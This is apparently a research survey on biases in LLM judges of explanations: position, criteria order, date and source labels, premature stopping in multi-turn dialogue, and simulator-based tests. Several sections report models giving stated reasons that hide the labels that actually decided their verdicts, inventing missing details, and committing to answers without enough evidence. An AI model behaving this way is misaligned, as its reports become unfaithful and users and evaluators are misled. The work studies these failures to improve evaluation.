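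The effect of order also doesn't cancel exactly when one method is much better, because a win rate cannot exceed 100%. Suppose A would win 90% of comparisons without any effect of order, and the judge picks the second of two equally good explanations 88% of the time. If the effect shifts the log-odds of winning by a fixed amount, A wins about 98% of the time when shown second and 55% when shown first. The average is 77%, so A stays ahead, but by much less than it would without the effect. A judge sensitive to order can therefore make explanation methods look more alike than they are.

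### Which position judges favour

Many judges favour the answer that comes first. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, each pair of answers was shown in both orders. Judges chose whichever answer came first both times in 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever came last both times in 4.2%. Most judges in *FormalRewardBench* (2026) also preferred the first of two mathematical proofs. Claude Opus 4.5 picked the correct proof 85.0% of the time when it came first and 69.7% when it came second, and GPT-5.2's rates were 69.7% and 58.6%. GPT-4o favoured the second proof, picking the correct one 45.7% of the time when it came first and 53.4% when it came second.

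Other studies found a preference for the last position. Padolsey's essay for the Collective Intelligence Project, *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, reports that eight models chose the second option about 61% of the time. When Claude Haiku 4.5 compared news summaries in both orders in *BayesJudge* (2026), it chose whichever summary came last both times in 794 cases and whichever came first both times in one case.

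Even the same judge can favour the first position in one study and the last in another. In *BayesJudge*, GPT-4o-mini chose whichever summary came last in both orders 273 times, and whichever came first 27 times. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), it favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions.

Prompt layout may explain some of these contradictions. Zarei and colleagues matched the lengths of the two summaries, then put the source article either before or after them. The table shows how often each judge chose the same position in both orders.

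| Judge | Article before: first chosen twice | Article before: last chosen twice | Article after: first chosen twice | Article after: last chosen twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3% | 1.0% | 7.2% | 25.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4% | 11.7% | 8.4% | 40.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7% | 17.3% | 10.2% | 35.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19.3% | 5.9% | 11.3% | 12.3% |

In seven of the eight settings, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. A judge of explanations often sees reference material too, such as the SHAP output that two narratives are based on. Where that material is placed could affect the judge's choice in the same way, although this experiment tested only summaries.

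#### Average lean and unstable verdicts

Some strong models have almost no average preference for a position. Norman and colleagues measured how far the first answer's win rate was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, but 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash (the same as in the worked example above) and 19.2 for the small Qwen 3 8B.

A judge with a small gap may still change many verdicts when the order is swapped. If it picks the first explanation in both orders on 20 pairs and the last in both orders on 20 others, its gap is zero, but its verdict changes on all 40 pairs. The judges in *PRIMEAPE* kept their verdicts in only 64.8% of comparisons on average. *LLMAdBench* (2026) reports an average swap error of 31.4% for eight judges comparing chatbot answers that contained advertising.

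Long texts seem especially hard to judge. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 picked the same position in both orders on 46.0% of the pairs in one dataset and 55.6% in another. Choosing at random each time would give 50%.

Soumik tested five judges for position bias using pairs of identical answers, and none had a preference above 0.04 on a scale from −1 to +1. But a judge can call identical answers a tie, so this result is weak evidence about position bias when explanations differ in wording and are close in quality.

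### What to do with verdicts that change

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares two common ways to combine a judge's results from the two orders. The first is Zheng and colleagues' remedy, which records a tie whenever the two verdicts disagree. The second adds the probabilities that the judge assigns to each outcome in the two orders. Suppose the judge gives A a 45% chance of being better when A comes first and 90% when A comes second. The verdicts disagree, so the first rule records a tie. The sums are 1.35 for A and 0.65 for B, so the second rule declares A the winner. Adding probabilities uses more information, but the result no longer shows that the verdict depended on order.

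On a benchmark of pairs in which one text is clearly better, the tie rule lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4% to 62.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 83.5% to 76.0%. Soumik concludes that the rule discards correct verdicts, but some of those verdicts were correct only by luck. When a judge picks the same position in both orders, one verdict is right and the other is wrong, so a single run gets about half of these pairs right without detecting the difference in quality.

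Letting the judge itself declare a tie can make its verdicts less consistent. When Zarei and colleagues added an "Equal" option to their plain prompt, the share of pairs with inconsistent verdicts rose in six of eight settings, partly because judges chose "Equal" in one order and a winner in the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 used the option on only one of 1,200 pairs with the article first, yet its inconsistency rate rose from 53.2% to 69.8%.

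The option worked better when judges rated one criterion at a time and first wrote an analysis of both summaries. Together, these two changes cut GPT-4o-mini's inconsistency from 82.2% to 36.4% when the article came last. But the judges then called more than half of the pairs equal in both orders and named a consistent winner in only 9% to 29% of cases. The procedure removes many unreliable verdicts but may leave too few to rank similar explanation methods.

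Telling the judge to ignore position is also unreliable. In one of Padolsey's tests, an instruction to avoid position bias increased the judge's preference for the second option by more than five percentage points.

### The order of criteria and scores

A judge that rates explanations one at a time can't favor one for coming first or last, but the prompt still lists the criteria in some order. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) had six open-weight models rate stories on six criteria and news summaries on four, and rotated the order of the criteria. Order significantly affected the scores in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. The largest effect was 0.80 points on a five-point scale, and the averages for each judge and dataset ranged from 0.21 to 0.53.

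Padolsey found that judges scored clarity about 3.5% lower when they rated it last, and calls this a recency bias. The name is confusing, since the judges did not favour anything recent. The cause is also unclear, because one rating can influence the next.

A fixed order of criteria is less of a problem for comparing explanation methods than for comparing criteria. If every method's explanations are judged with the same prompt, any shift in the clarity score affects them all, though not necessarily by the same amount. A claim that explanations are clearer than they are actionable could partly reflect the order of the questions, but the gap in XAI-Arena is probably too large for order alone to explain.

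The order in which the prompt describes the possible scores also affects which score a judge chooses. Xu and colleagues rotated the five score descriptions so that each appeared equally often in each position, so an unbiased judge would choose each position 20% of the time. On summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%, while GPT-OSS-20B chose the first 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. Averaging scores over the rotated orders, instead of using only the usual order, changed which of four texts scored highest for 15% to 41% of prompts. Random orders worked about as well as exact rotation. For judges that benefited, using three orders improved agreement with people about two-thirds as much as using ten.

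### Labels that say a text is new

The effect of a date label is separate from the effect of position. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, took 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench. Using invented labels, they told the judge that one text in each pair was written in 2025 and the other in 1950, then switched the labels while keeping the texts and their order fixed.

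| Judge | Texts | First text chosen when labelled new | First text chosen when labelled old | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | ELI5 answers | 72% | 42% | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | ELI5 answers | 58% | 42% | 16 |
| GPT-4o | LitBench stories | 77% | 61% | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | LitBench stories | 77% | 73% | 4 |

The shift is a difference between two totals, as in the worked example, although the paper describes it as the proportion of verdicts that changed. That proportion is at least as large as the shift and may be larger, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. The shift of four points is small enough to be chance. The published results include no condition without labels, so they don't show whether "new" helped a text or "old" hurt it.

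A date can matter for a factual answer, since an explanation of genetics from 1950 would probably be out of date. But the judge had the full text and could have looked for outdated claims. A date gives no obvious reason to prefer one story over the other.

Dates also influence how language models rank search results. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025), Fang, Tao and colleagues asked four open models which of two equally relevant passages better answered a query, then dated the preferred passage 1980 and the other 2025. Between 9% and 25% of the preferences reversed, depending on the model. These rates may overstate the effect of recency. The preferred passage always got the older date, so reversals caused merely by adding text would also count.

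*The Silent Judge* also found that judges favoured texts labelled as written by humans over texts labelled as written by LLMs, by up to 22 points for Gemini on stories, and that GPT-4o favoured "experts" most. This gives some indirect support to the suspicion that XAI-Arena's judge responded to the names "SHAP" and "LIME" in its prompt. An explanation method that the prompt describes as new or improved might gain in the same way, so the safest prompt leaves out names, dates and version labels.

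### Judges' stated reasons

Each judge in *The Silent Judge* also had to give a brief reason for its choice. The reasons referred to qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness, and none mentioned the date or source labels.

Switching the dates on the ELI5 answers changed at least 30 of GPT-4o's 100 verdicts. For each of those pairs, the label must have decided at least one of the two verdicts, so accurate reasons would have mentioned the dates in at least 30 of 200 cases. None of GPT-4o's reasons did. The requested output format put the choice before the reason, so the reasons probably did not affect the decision.

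*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with six judges, found some exceptions. For five of the judges, the table gives the shift caused by the date labels and the share of reasons that mentioned the labels.

| Judge | Shift on ELI5 | Reasons mentioning dates | Shift on LitBench | Reasons mentioning dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
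| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |

The sixth judge, Claude 3 Haiku, had the largest shift on stories, 71 points, and never mentioned the dates. Gemma and Qwen often mentioned the dates on ELI5 but rarely or never on stories, where the labels still shifted their verdicts by about 30 points.

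Judges also mentioned labels that had little or no effect on their choices. On ELI5, Qwen referred to the author's supposed ethnicity in 46% of its reasons and Gemma in 25%, but switching those labels shifted Qwen's choices by only three points and Gemma's by zero. A judge's written reasons are therefore weak evidence of whether a label affected its choice. Switching the label and comparing the verdicts is a much better test.

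In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) studied how labels affect LLM judges' verdicts and written reasons. Five small open models compared pairs of summaries, and in most pairs both summaries were paraphrases by the same LLM. In one condition, the prompt labelled one summary as the work of an LLM and the other as the work of a traditional summarisation program. The other conditions switched these labels, attached an uninformative badge, or gave no labels.

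With a plain prompt, all the movement in verdicts went in the direction that the original labels favoured, but almost none did when the labels were switched. This pattern would be expected if adding labels pushed the judges toward the same outcome whatever the labels said. The measure is the share of movement in the favoured direction, so it can reach its maximum even when few verdicts change.

The judges' reasons changed substantially even when their verdicts stayed the same. Tapwal and colleagues report an average distance of 0.75 to 0.81 between the reasons given with and without labels, on a scale from 0 to 1. Under their formula, distances this large would require the two texts to have nearly opposite meanings, which is implausible. The figures may instead be the share of reasons that changed by more than some threshold. A change in the reasons doesn't by itself prove that the label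 influenced the judge, because any change to a prompt can alter the wording of the output.

Their remedy is to have the judge collect evidence before it states a preference. The judge first writes notes on each criterion with quotations from the texts, then scores the summaries from those notes alone, and finally gives a verdict. When the true labels replaced false ones after a first verdict, 5% to 22% of verdicts changed under this procedure, compared with 76% to 85% under the plain prompt. Asking the judge to assess each criterion without first recording the evidence did not help, and 76% to 82% of verdicts still changed.

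The evidence-first judges also called 82% to 94% of the near-identical pairs ties, while the plain prompt produced almost none. A tie is the right verdict for paraphrases, but so many ties leave few verdicts for a label to change. Tapwal and colleagues did not check the verdicts against human judgments, so the experiment does not show whether the procedure helps judges choose between explanations that really differ.

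## Early endings, wrong assumptions and last-turn bias in multi-turn judging

The judges discussed so far mostly received all their evidence in one prompt, but some explanations are conversations. For example, a bank customer asks why a loan was refused, gets an answer, and then asks what would have changed the decision. An LLM judge can read the finished transcript, follow the dialogue turn by turn and give its verdict once it has enough evidence, or question the explainer directly.

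A judge that controls the length of the examination can end it prematurely, reaching a verdict before gathering the needed evidence. A judge of finished transcripts cannot make this mistake. A judge that asks the questions also determines what evidence there will be, because a fact it never asks about may never come up.

Any judge of a dialogue, including one that reads the transcript, may also fill a gap with an assumption and keep it after a later turn contradicts it, or give the latest turn too much weight (last-turn bias).

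### How the stopping point decides the winner

Suppose four facts matter for the loan prediction in the opening example: the credit amount, the applicant's age, the fact that the applicant rents, and the purpose of the loan. Method A gives the first three in its first answer and adds nothing afterwards, whatever the judge asks. Method B gives one fact per turn.

| After turn | Facts from A | Facts from B | Ahead |
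|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | A |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | A |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | Tie |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | B |

A judge that counts facts perfectly will prefer A if it stops after two turns and B if it stops after four. If it examines many predictions like this one, stopping after two turns in 60% of them and after four in the rest, A's win rate will be 60% solely because of when the judge stopped.

The judge also isn't told that there are four facts to find. A's first answer looks complete, so a judge that decides when to stop may stop there and miss that the purpose of the loan was left out. If it stops B after two turns, it has only the amount and the age and must guess the rest. In this example, the SHAP value for renting pushed toward good credit risk, so a guess based on the common-sense assumption that renting counts against a borrower would be wrong.

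Uneven attention can change the result even when the judge reads the whole conversation. Suppose it gives facts from the two middle turns half weight. B's four facts then count as 1 + ½ + ½ + 1 = 3, and A's three facts, all from the first turn, also count as 3, so the two tie even though B gave more information.

### Instructions revealed piece by piece

The largest experiment on this kind of failure tested assistants rather than judges. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split 600 instructions, which LLMs normally receive in one message, across several turns. One maths problem is to work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs at 20 per hour if 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then mentions the rate, the target and the melting in later turns.

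Another LLM played the user and revealed at most one piece of the instruction per turn. Each conversation ended when the assistant gave a correct answer or the user had nothing left to reveal. Laban and Hayashi ran 15 models on six tasks: writing code, database queries, software commands, table captions and document summaries, and solving maths problems. They did ten runs per instruction in each condition and collected more than 200,000 conversations.

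Performance was 39% lower on average than when the models got the whole instruction at once. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on code fell from 97.4 to 68.1. When all the pieces arrived together as a bulleted list, models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the splitting itself did little harm. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two turns were enough to cause the problem.

Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Laban and Hayashi defined a model's best-case performance as the 90th percentile of its ten scores on an instruction, and its unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Best-case performance fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%, leaving a gap of about 50 points between good and bad runs of the same task. The two GPT models still had a gap of about 30 points when the temperature, which controls randomness, was set to zero, because one different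 word in an early turn can change the rest of the conversation. If judges are similarly inconsistent, one examination per explanation method is too few to rank the methods, even at temperature zero.

#### Four causes

Laban and Hayashi identify four habits that contribute to the loss.

On five of the six tasks, the models scored higher in the runs with the shortest replies than in those with the longest. Longer replies tend to contain more assumptions, which the model may later confuse with what the user asked for. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, wrote replies a third longer on average than the other models did, and lost about as much performance.

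They also answered too early. On code and maths, the score rose with the time the model waited before its first full answer:

| First full answer came in | Average score |
|---|---|
| First fifth of the conversation | 30.9 |
| Second fifth | 40.5 |
| Third fifth | 51.7 |
| Fourth fifth | 60.4 |
| Last fifth | 64.4 |

On the other four tasks, models usually answered in the first turn, so this comparison was impossible. The table doesn't show that forcing a model to wait would double its score, because the models chose when to answer and may have answered early on different problems from those where they waited. The stopping rule could also exaggerate the gap. If the fifths refer to the turns that took place, a correct first answer always falls in the last fifth because it ends the conversation.

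When information was missing, the models invented it. In one conversation, the user wanted the total calories in some pastries but had not yet described them. Llama 3.1 8B made up four pastries in its first reply and kept updating details it had assumed. Its final answer gave the calories for only the mini blueberry muffins, which was half of the calculation.

Finally, the models relied too heavily on their earlier answers. Their last attempts were 20% to 300% longer than answers to the complete instruction, depending on the task. Even correct programs were 27% longer, which suggests that the models kept patching old attempts when they should have started again.

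#### Forgotten middle turns

The summary task shows which turns the models used. The user supplied two new documents per turn, and the model updated a summary with citations. After two turns, 48% of the citations referred to documents from the first turn and 49% to documents from the second. After eight turns, 20% referred to documents from the eighth turn and only 8% to those from the second or third turn. An even split would give each turn 12.5%. The documents were in random order, so differences in relevance can't explain the pattern. The pattern was generally weaker in stronger models.

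Missing citations do not always mean missing facts, because each main point in this task appeared in three documents. But an explainer like method B states each fact only once, so a judge that overlooks a middle turn misses any fact stated there.

#### From assistants to judges

Laban and Hayashi expect performance to drop less in classification than in writing, because a model that writes has to keep revising its own text. Judging may therefore be easier than their tasks, since a verdict is short. They also found no drop in performance on translation, where a model can handle each turn's sentences separately. A judge can likewise check each of an explainer's answers separately, but its verdict has to combine them all.

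An assistant that answered too early still received the remaining pieces and could correct itself, but a judge that ends the examination too early receives no further information that could lead it to revise its verdict.

The newest of the 15 models date from spring 2025, so the 39% figure probably doesn't describe current models. But tests on 2026 models show that they still often answer without enough information.

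### Early commitment in newer models

Doctors use the term "premature closure" for settling on a diagnosis before they have enough information. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, measured it in five models. They removed the correct option from 250 multiple-choice questions in MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, and told the models they could decline to answer. They also gave the models 861 health questions, some of which called for a clarifying question, a warning or a referral. The table shows how often each model answered when it should have held back, with and without a prompt that encouraged caution.

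| Model | No correct option | With caution prompt | Health questions | With caution prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 42% | 21% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 65% | 25% | 19% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 29% | 24% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 48% | 34% | 28% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 53% | 45% | 38% |

The averages for health questions combine very different rates. When information was missing, the models committed too early in 5% to 36% of cases that sounded urgent and in 73% to 96% of cases where nothing sounded dangerous. An incomplete explanation of why a customer might leave a phone company resembles the second group, since nothing in it signals danger, but this is only an analogy because the models were answering questions, not judging explanations. LLMs also graded the open-ended answers.

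The caution prompt helped every model. Grok 3 improved a lot but became less accurate on questions that did have a correct option, so its improvement came partly from being more reluctant to answer at all. The other four lost only about one percentage point of accuracy on these questions on average, which suggests they got better at recognising when no option was right.

#### Investigators that close cases

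*Not Until the Evidence Says So* (Bi, Wang and Ma, 2026) offers a closer parallel, in which LLMs investigate accidents, vehicle defects and server failures. The model starts with a short record and a list of neutral titles for the remaining evidence. It can request up to 12 items per turn, and within 15 turns it must either close the case with a cause or leave it open and name what is missing. A judge that questions an explainer makes much the same decision.

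In 64 test cases, Gemini 3.8 Flash found the right cause 84% of the time. It also settled on a cause in 17 of the 41 cases where the official investigators could not determine one. Finding the cause and recognising that the evidence is insufficient therefore seem to be separate abilities.

Bi and colleagues then tested whether the decision to close depended on the evidence. They took 23 cases with a known cause and removed the items that supported the conclusion. For comparison, they removed the same number of other items.

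| Model | Closed with other items removed | Closed with supporting items removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 93% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 93% | 87% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained on example investigations | 52% | 26% |

Gemini and the untrained Qwen model still closed nearly every case when the evidence for closing it was missing. Some of these decisions may have been justified, because the missing evidence was what GPT-6 Sol had cited, and the file could have contained other good evidence. Training made the small Qwen model much more sensitive to missing evidence but also too cautious. In the main test, it closed only 45% of the cases it should have.

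The same design would work for judges of explanations. Researchers could edit the explainer's answers to remove the facts a verdict depends on, then check whether the judge keeps asking questions. Removing an equal number of irrelevant statements instead would show whether the judge reacts to the missing facts or just to having less text.

#### Stopping too late

Some models keep a debate going instead of stopping early. In *Meta-Moderator*, Hu, Wan and colleagues (2026) had two small LLMs debate a question while a third, the moderator, decided after each round whether to continue or to stop and give the final answer. Untrained moderators, given only a prompt, often used nearly all five available rounds. Training reduced the number of rounds and improved accuracy on most of the benchmarks.

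The difference may arise because disagreement between two debaters gives a moderator an obvious reason to continue, while a confident but incomplete explanation gives a judge none. The moderators were also much smaller models than Gemini 3.8 Flash or GPT-5.4, so the studies don't isolate the cause. They do show that we cannot assume every judge stops too early.

### How well LLMs judge conversations

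Two studies directly test judges of conversations, though neither lets the judge decide when to stop. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) created pairs of conversations about the same document and planted one flaw in a single turn of one conversation in each pair. To get credit, a judge had to name the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw. Twenty-one judges assessed the 652 of 1,200 pairs that remained after automatic checks and filtering.

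Tang and colleagues gave both the judges and the pairs ratings on one scale, similar to the ratings of chess players. A judge's chance of getting a pair fully right follows from the difference:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + 10^((pair rating − judge rating) / 400))

Among the hardest flaws was failing to ask for clarification, where the assistant picks one reading of an ambiguous question and answers it confidently. Pairs with this flaw had a median rating of 1525, compared with 849 for pairs in which the assistant invented an answer that the document did not contain. The formula implies these chances on a typical pair of each kind:

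| Judge | Rating | Invented answer | Failure to ask for clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1959 | 99.8% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1706 | 99% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1510 | 98% | 48% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 762 | 38% | 1% |

Many judges thus have trouble recognising when other models make assumptions, as Laban and Hayashi found assistants tend to do. A judge could give a high score to an explainer that misunderstood the user's question but answered a different one well.

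Part of the difficulty comes from the test. Weak judges often misclassified this flaw as evasion and received no credit, even if they had found the right turn. Some labels were also doubtful. When Tang and colleagues checked 120 pairs by hand, they rejected 17 as ambiguous or wrong, and 11 of these concerned clarification.

#### Deliberating too little

Tang and colleagues were surprised that Claude Opus 4.7 ranked below the smaller Sonnet 4.6. Opus 4.7 adjusts how long it reasons and wrote only 549 tokens per verdict, compared with 1,723 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They conclude that Opus 4.7 decides after too little deliberation. Four revised prompts, including one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, did not raise it to the level of the older Opus 4.6. If they are right, this is a kind of early ending within a single judgment, where all the evidence is already available.

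The evidence for this account is mixed. Several judges that wrote 7,000 to 10,000 tokens per verdict did worse than GPT-5.5, which wrote 934. The ranking also depended on which model had written the conversations. Opus 4.7 came eleventh on the main set, which GPT-5.5 wrote, but third on a smaller set that Opus 4.7 wrote itself. Its low position on the main set may therefore have as much to do with unfamiliar conversations as with haste.

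Since the position of every planted flaw is known, the same data could test for last-turn bias. If judges find flaws in the last turn more often than equally difficult ones in the middle, they are giving the middle turns too little attention.

#### Conversations about SHAP and counterfactuals

In *SIMXAI*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied conversations that explain a model's predictions. Their system uses an LLM to interpret the user's question, call an explanation method such as SHAP or a counterfactual generator, and put the result into words. They compared the labels of an LLM judge, Llama 3.1 8B, with those of a human annotator.

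The judge and the annotator agreed about 90% of the time on whether an answer was faithful to the explanation method's output, though not necessarily to the explained model. But between 91.5% and 93.6% of the answers were faithful so, as with Porbeck and colleagues' pass–fail labels, a judge that labelled every answer faithful would have agreed with the annotator at least as often.

Agreement was lowest, at 76.6%, on whether a question about heart-rate predictions depended on earlier turns. This matters for multi-turn judging because a judge cannot assess an answer without identifying what "it" or "that feature" refers to. The judge is a small model from 2024, and a current one might do much better.

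Nguyen and colleagues also ran a user study in which 30 people questioned two explainers about a diabetes classifier and answered questions about what they had learned. Both explainers used the same explanation methods. People took 12.4 turns on average with the older explainer and got 59.0% of the questions right, compared with 10.0 turns and 92.1% with the new one. Explainers can therefore differ in how quickly they convey information as well as in how much, as methods A and B do.

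None of the experiments described here has an LLM judge question an explainer and decide when to stop, so there is very little direct evidence on whether judges stop too early when evaluating explanations. It is reasonable to suspect that they do, because assistants, medical advisers and investigators all commit too early under some conditions. But we cannot infer from their error rates how often a judge would do so, or which explanation methods this would disadvantage.

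### Ways to control the ending

#### A fixed number of turns

The simplest remedy is to give every method the same number of turns, so that the judge cannot stop early for one and continue for another. But the researcher's choice of number then decides the winner, since two turns favour A and four favour B. Reporting the result after every turn is better because it shows readers both A's early lead and B's later one. Which lead matters more depends on how long real users are likely to keep asking questions.

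A judge that gives a provisional verdict after each turn may stick with its early verdicts, as the assistants did with their early answers. A new copy of the judge should therefore produce each verdict from the transcript up to that point, without seeing the previous verdicts. If a method has nothing left to add, a fixed length can also make it repeat itself or invent something.

#### A sequential test

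A sequential probability ratio test continues until the evidence is strong enough in one direction. The statistician Abraham Wald developed it, and Morandi (2026), in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, applied it to stopping debates. The test compares two hypotheses. After each observation, it adds the logarithm of how much more likely that observation is under the second hypothesis than under the first. It stops when the sum reaches an upper or a lower threshold:

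upper threshold = log((1 − β) / α)

lower threshold = log(β / (1 − α))

Here α is the accepted risk of wrongly choosing the second hypothesis, and β is the risk of wrongly choosing the first. With both at 5%, the thresholds are +2.94 and −2.94.

For explanations, the first hypothesis might be that an explainer answers 40% of questions correctly, and the second that it answers 80% correctly. A correct answer then adds log(0.8 / 0.4) = 0.69, and a wrong one adds log(0.2 / 0.6) = −1.10. The explainer needs at least five correct answers to pass and at least three wrong ones to fail, so no examination can end after two turns.

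The test assumes that observations are independent and equally informative, but those from methods A and B are not. If a turn counts as a success when it brings a new fact, A has one success followed by failures and fails the test after the fifth turn, even though it gave three of the four facts. B has four successes, which add up to 2.77, just short of passing, and then runs out of facts. The test suits questions drawn at random from a large set better than a dialogue that gradually uses up its content.

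The stopping test also needs a useful signal. In Morandi's experiment, an LLM judge scored how far three debaters agreed after each round. On school maths problems, the test stopped after 1.01 rounds on average and reached 97.0% accuracy, compared with 99.0% for five fixed rounds. On multiple-choice knowledge questions, the judge's scores were no different for right and wrong answers, and the test ran to its limit of eight rounds 99.5% of the time. Running to the limit wasted computation but revealed that the scores were uninformative. To set up the test for explanations, researchers would first need some explanations whose quality they had established without the judge. Otherwise the test could stop with high confidence based on scores that measure only plausibility.

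#### Separate stopping and verdict steps

Another option is to have one model or program decide when the examination ends and another give the verdict. The stopping decision must not depend on how convincing the explainer sounds, so it could be based on a list of questions that must be answered. The judge then cannot end the examination just because it already favours one explanation.

The *Meta-Moderator* experiments tested the two steps separately, though in debates. On general knowledge questions, the untrained moderator reached 61.6% accuracy. Using the trained moderator only to decide when to stop gave 62.2% or 62.4%, depending on how the final answer was chosen, and using it only for the final answer after three rounds gave 63.6%. Using it for both gave 67.2%. Separating the steps therefore isn't automatically better, and a good stopping rule helps little if the verdict that follows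 is poor. At the second step, the untrained moderator gave a wrong answer in 77 of the 385 cases where a debater had proposed the right one. Training reduced this to 15 of 351.

Separating the steps at least makes such failures visible. If a judge reaches the wrong verdict on a complete transcript, more turns will not correct it.

#### A final recap

Repeating the evidence before the verdict can reduce forgetting. Laban and Hayashi tested two forms of repetition on four tasks:

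| How the model got the instruction | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Whole instruction at once | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, then a final recap | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| One new piece per turn, with all earlier pieces repeated | 61.8 | 65.3 |

The final recap recovered about half of the loss, though some of the gain may come from the extra attempt it gave the models. The models did far better when they received all the pieces in one message, probably because the conversation then contained no earlier mistakes to build on.

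For judging, this is a reason to give the evidence to a new judge rather than remind the first one of it. A program can copy the explainer's answers word for word into a new prompt and leave out the first judge's comments and provisional verdicts. If the first judge summarises the answers instead, it may present its own assumptions as facts. Copying preserves the answers' style and length, so it does not protect against fluency or verbosity bias.

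A recap cannot include evidence that the judge never collected. If the examination of B ends after two turns, even a perfect recap contains only two of B's four facts. A sensible procedure would therefore give every method the same generous number of turns and then have a fresh judge assess the collected answers. Several runs per method would show how much the result depends on the particular conversation.

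## Testing explanations by having an LLM predict the explained model

Most of the judges described so far give an opinion about an explanation. Researchers can instead give an LLM a task that a good explanation should make easier, which is to predict the explained model's outputs on other inputs. This LLM simulator makes its predictions once without the explanation and once with it, and the difference is the explanation's score:

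gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, also divide the gain by the largest gain that was possible:

normalised gain = gain / (1 − accuracy without the explanation)

Suppose a simulator has to predict the German Credit classifier's decisions on ten more applicants, several of whom have no checking account. The classifier counts a missing account in the applicant's favour. The simulator assumes the opposite and gets only six decisions right. It then tries again with one of two letters (the numbers are invented):

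| Explanation shown | Correct out of ten | Gain | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | | |
| Letter that reports the classifier's rule correctly | 9 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Letter with the plausible falsehood | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The false letter repeats what the simulator would predict without it, so it gets no credit, however well it reads. Normalising helps when comparing explained models if some are easier to predict than others. It doesn't change the ranking of explanations of the same model, since they share a baseline.

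### From human studies to LLM simulators

The first simulators were people. In 2020, Hase and Bansal distinguished two versions of the test. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation, then predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, its output and an explanation, then predicts the output for a changed version of the input. Counterfactual simulation is safer because an explanation often reveals the output it explains.

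*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) applied counterfactual simulation to the explanations LLMs write for their own answers. In one example, GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a BLT sandwich in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people rarely eat pork. When asked whether it was hard to find pork belly there, it answered no. The explanation was accurate about Morocco, but a reader relying on it would have predicted the wrong answer to the second question.

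Chen and colleagues scored explanations on two measures. Precision is the share of follow-up questions on which a reader's inference matches the model's actual answer. Generality is one minus the average similarity between the follow-up questions that the explanation allows a reader to answer, so explanations that apply widely score higher. GPT-4's precision was 81% to 84% on yes-or-no questions. When the researchers forced a model to justify the answer it had rejected, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the measure can detect bad explanations.

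People also rated the plausibility of each explanation. These ratings had almost no correlation with precision (0.012), although different raters' scores correlated with one another at 0.388. Explanations can therefore rank quite differently on a test of prediction than on a test of how convincing they are.

The argument for replacing people with an LLM was that GPT-4's inferences on the yes-or-no questions agreed with people's (kappa of 0.486) about as well as people agreed with one another (0.504). But both GPT-4 and the people were told to follow the explanation where it applied and to fill any gaps from their own knowledge. For example, the explanation "omnivores can use chopsticks" implies a yes for pigs only if the reader knows that pigs are omnivores. Follow-up questions that are too different from the original mostly test such knowledge. In an example that Mayne and colleagues repeat,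 a model explains that a hummingbird weighs more than a pea, and the follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill.

Precision also has no baseline, so it doesn't separate what the explanation contributed from what the reader could have guessed without it. The automated benchmark *ALMANACS* (2023) included a no-explanation baseline. Averaged over its topics, none of the four explanation methods tested improved an LLM's predictions of two language models' behavior over that baseline.

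#### ConSim

Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, used simulation to rank methods for explaining text classifiers. The methods they compared extract "concepts" from the activity inside a classifier and display each one as a short list of words. The test has three phases:

1. The simulator reads a description of the task, sometimes with the concepts that matter most for each class.
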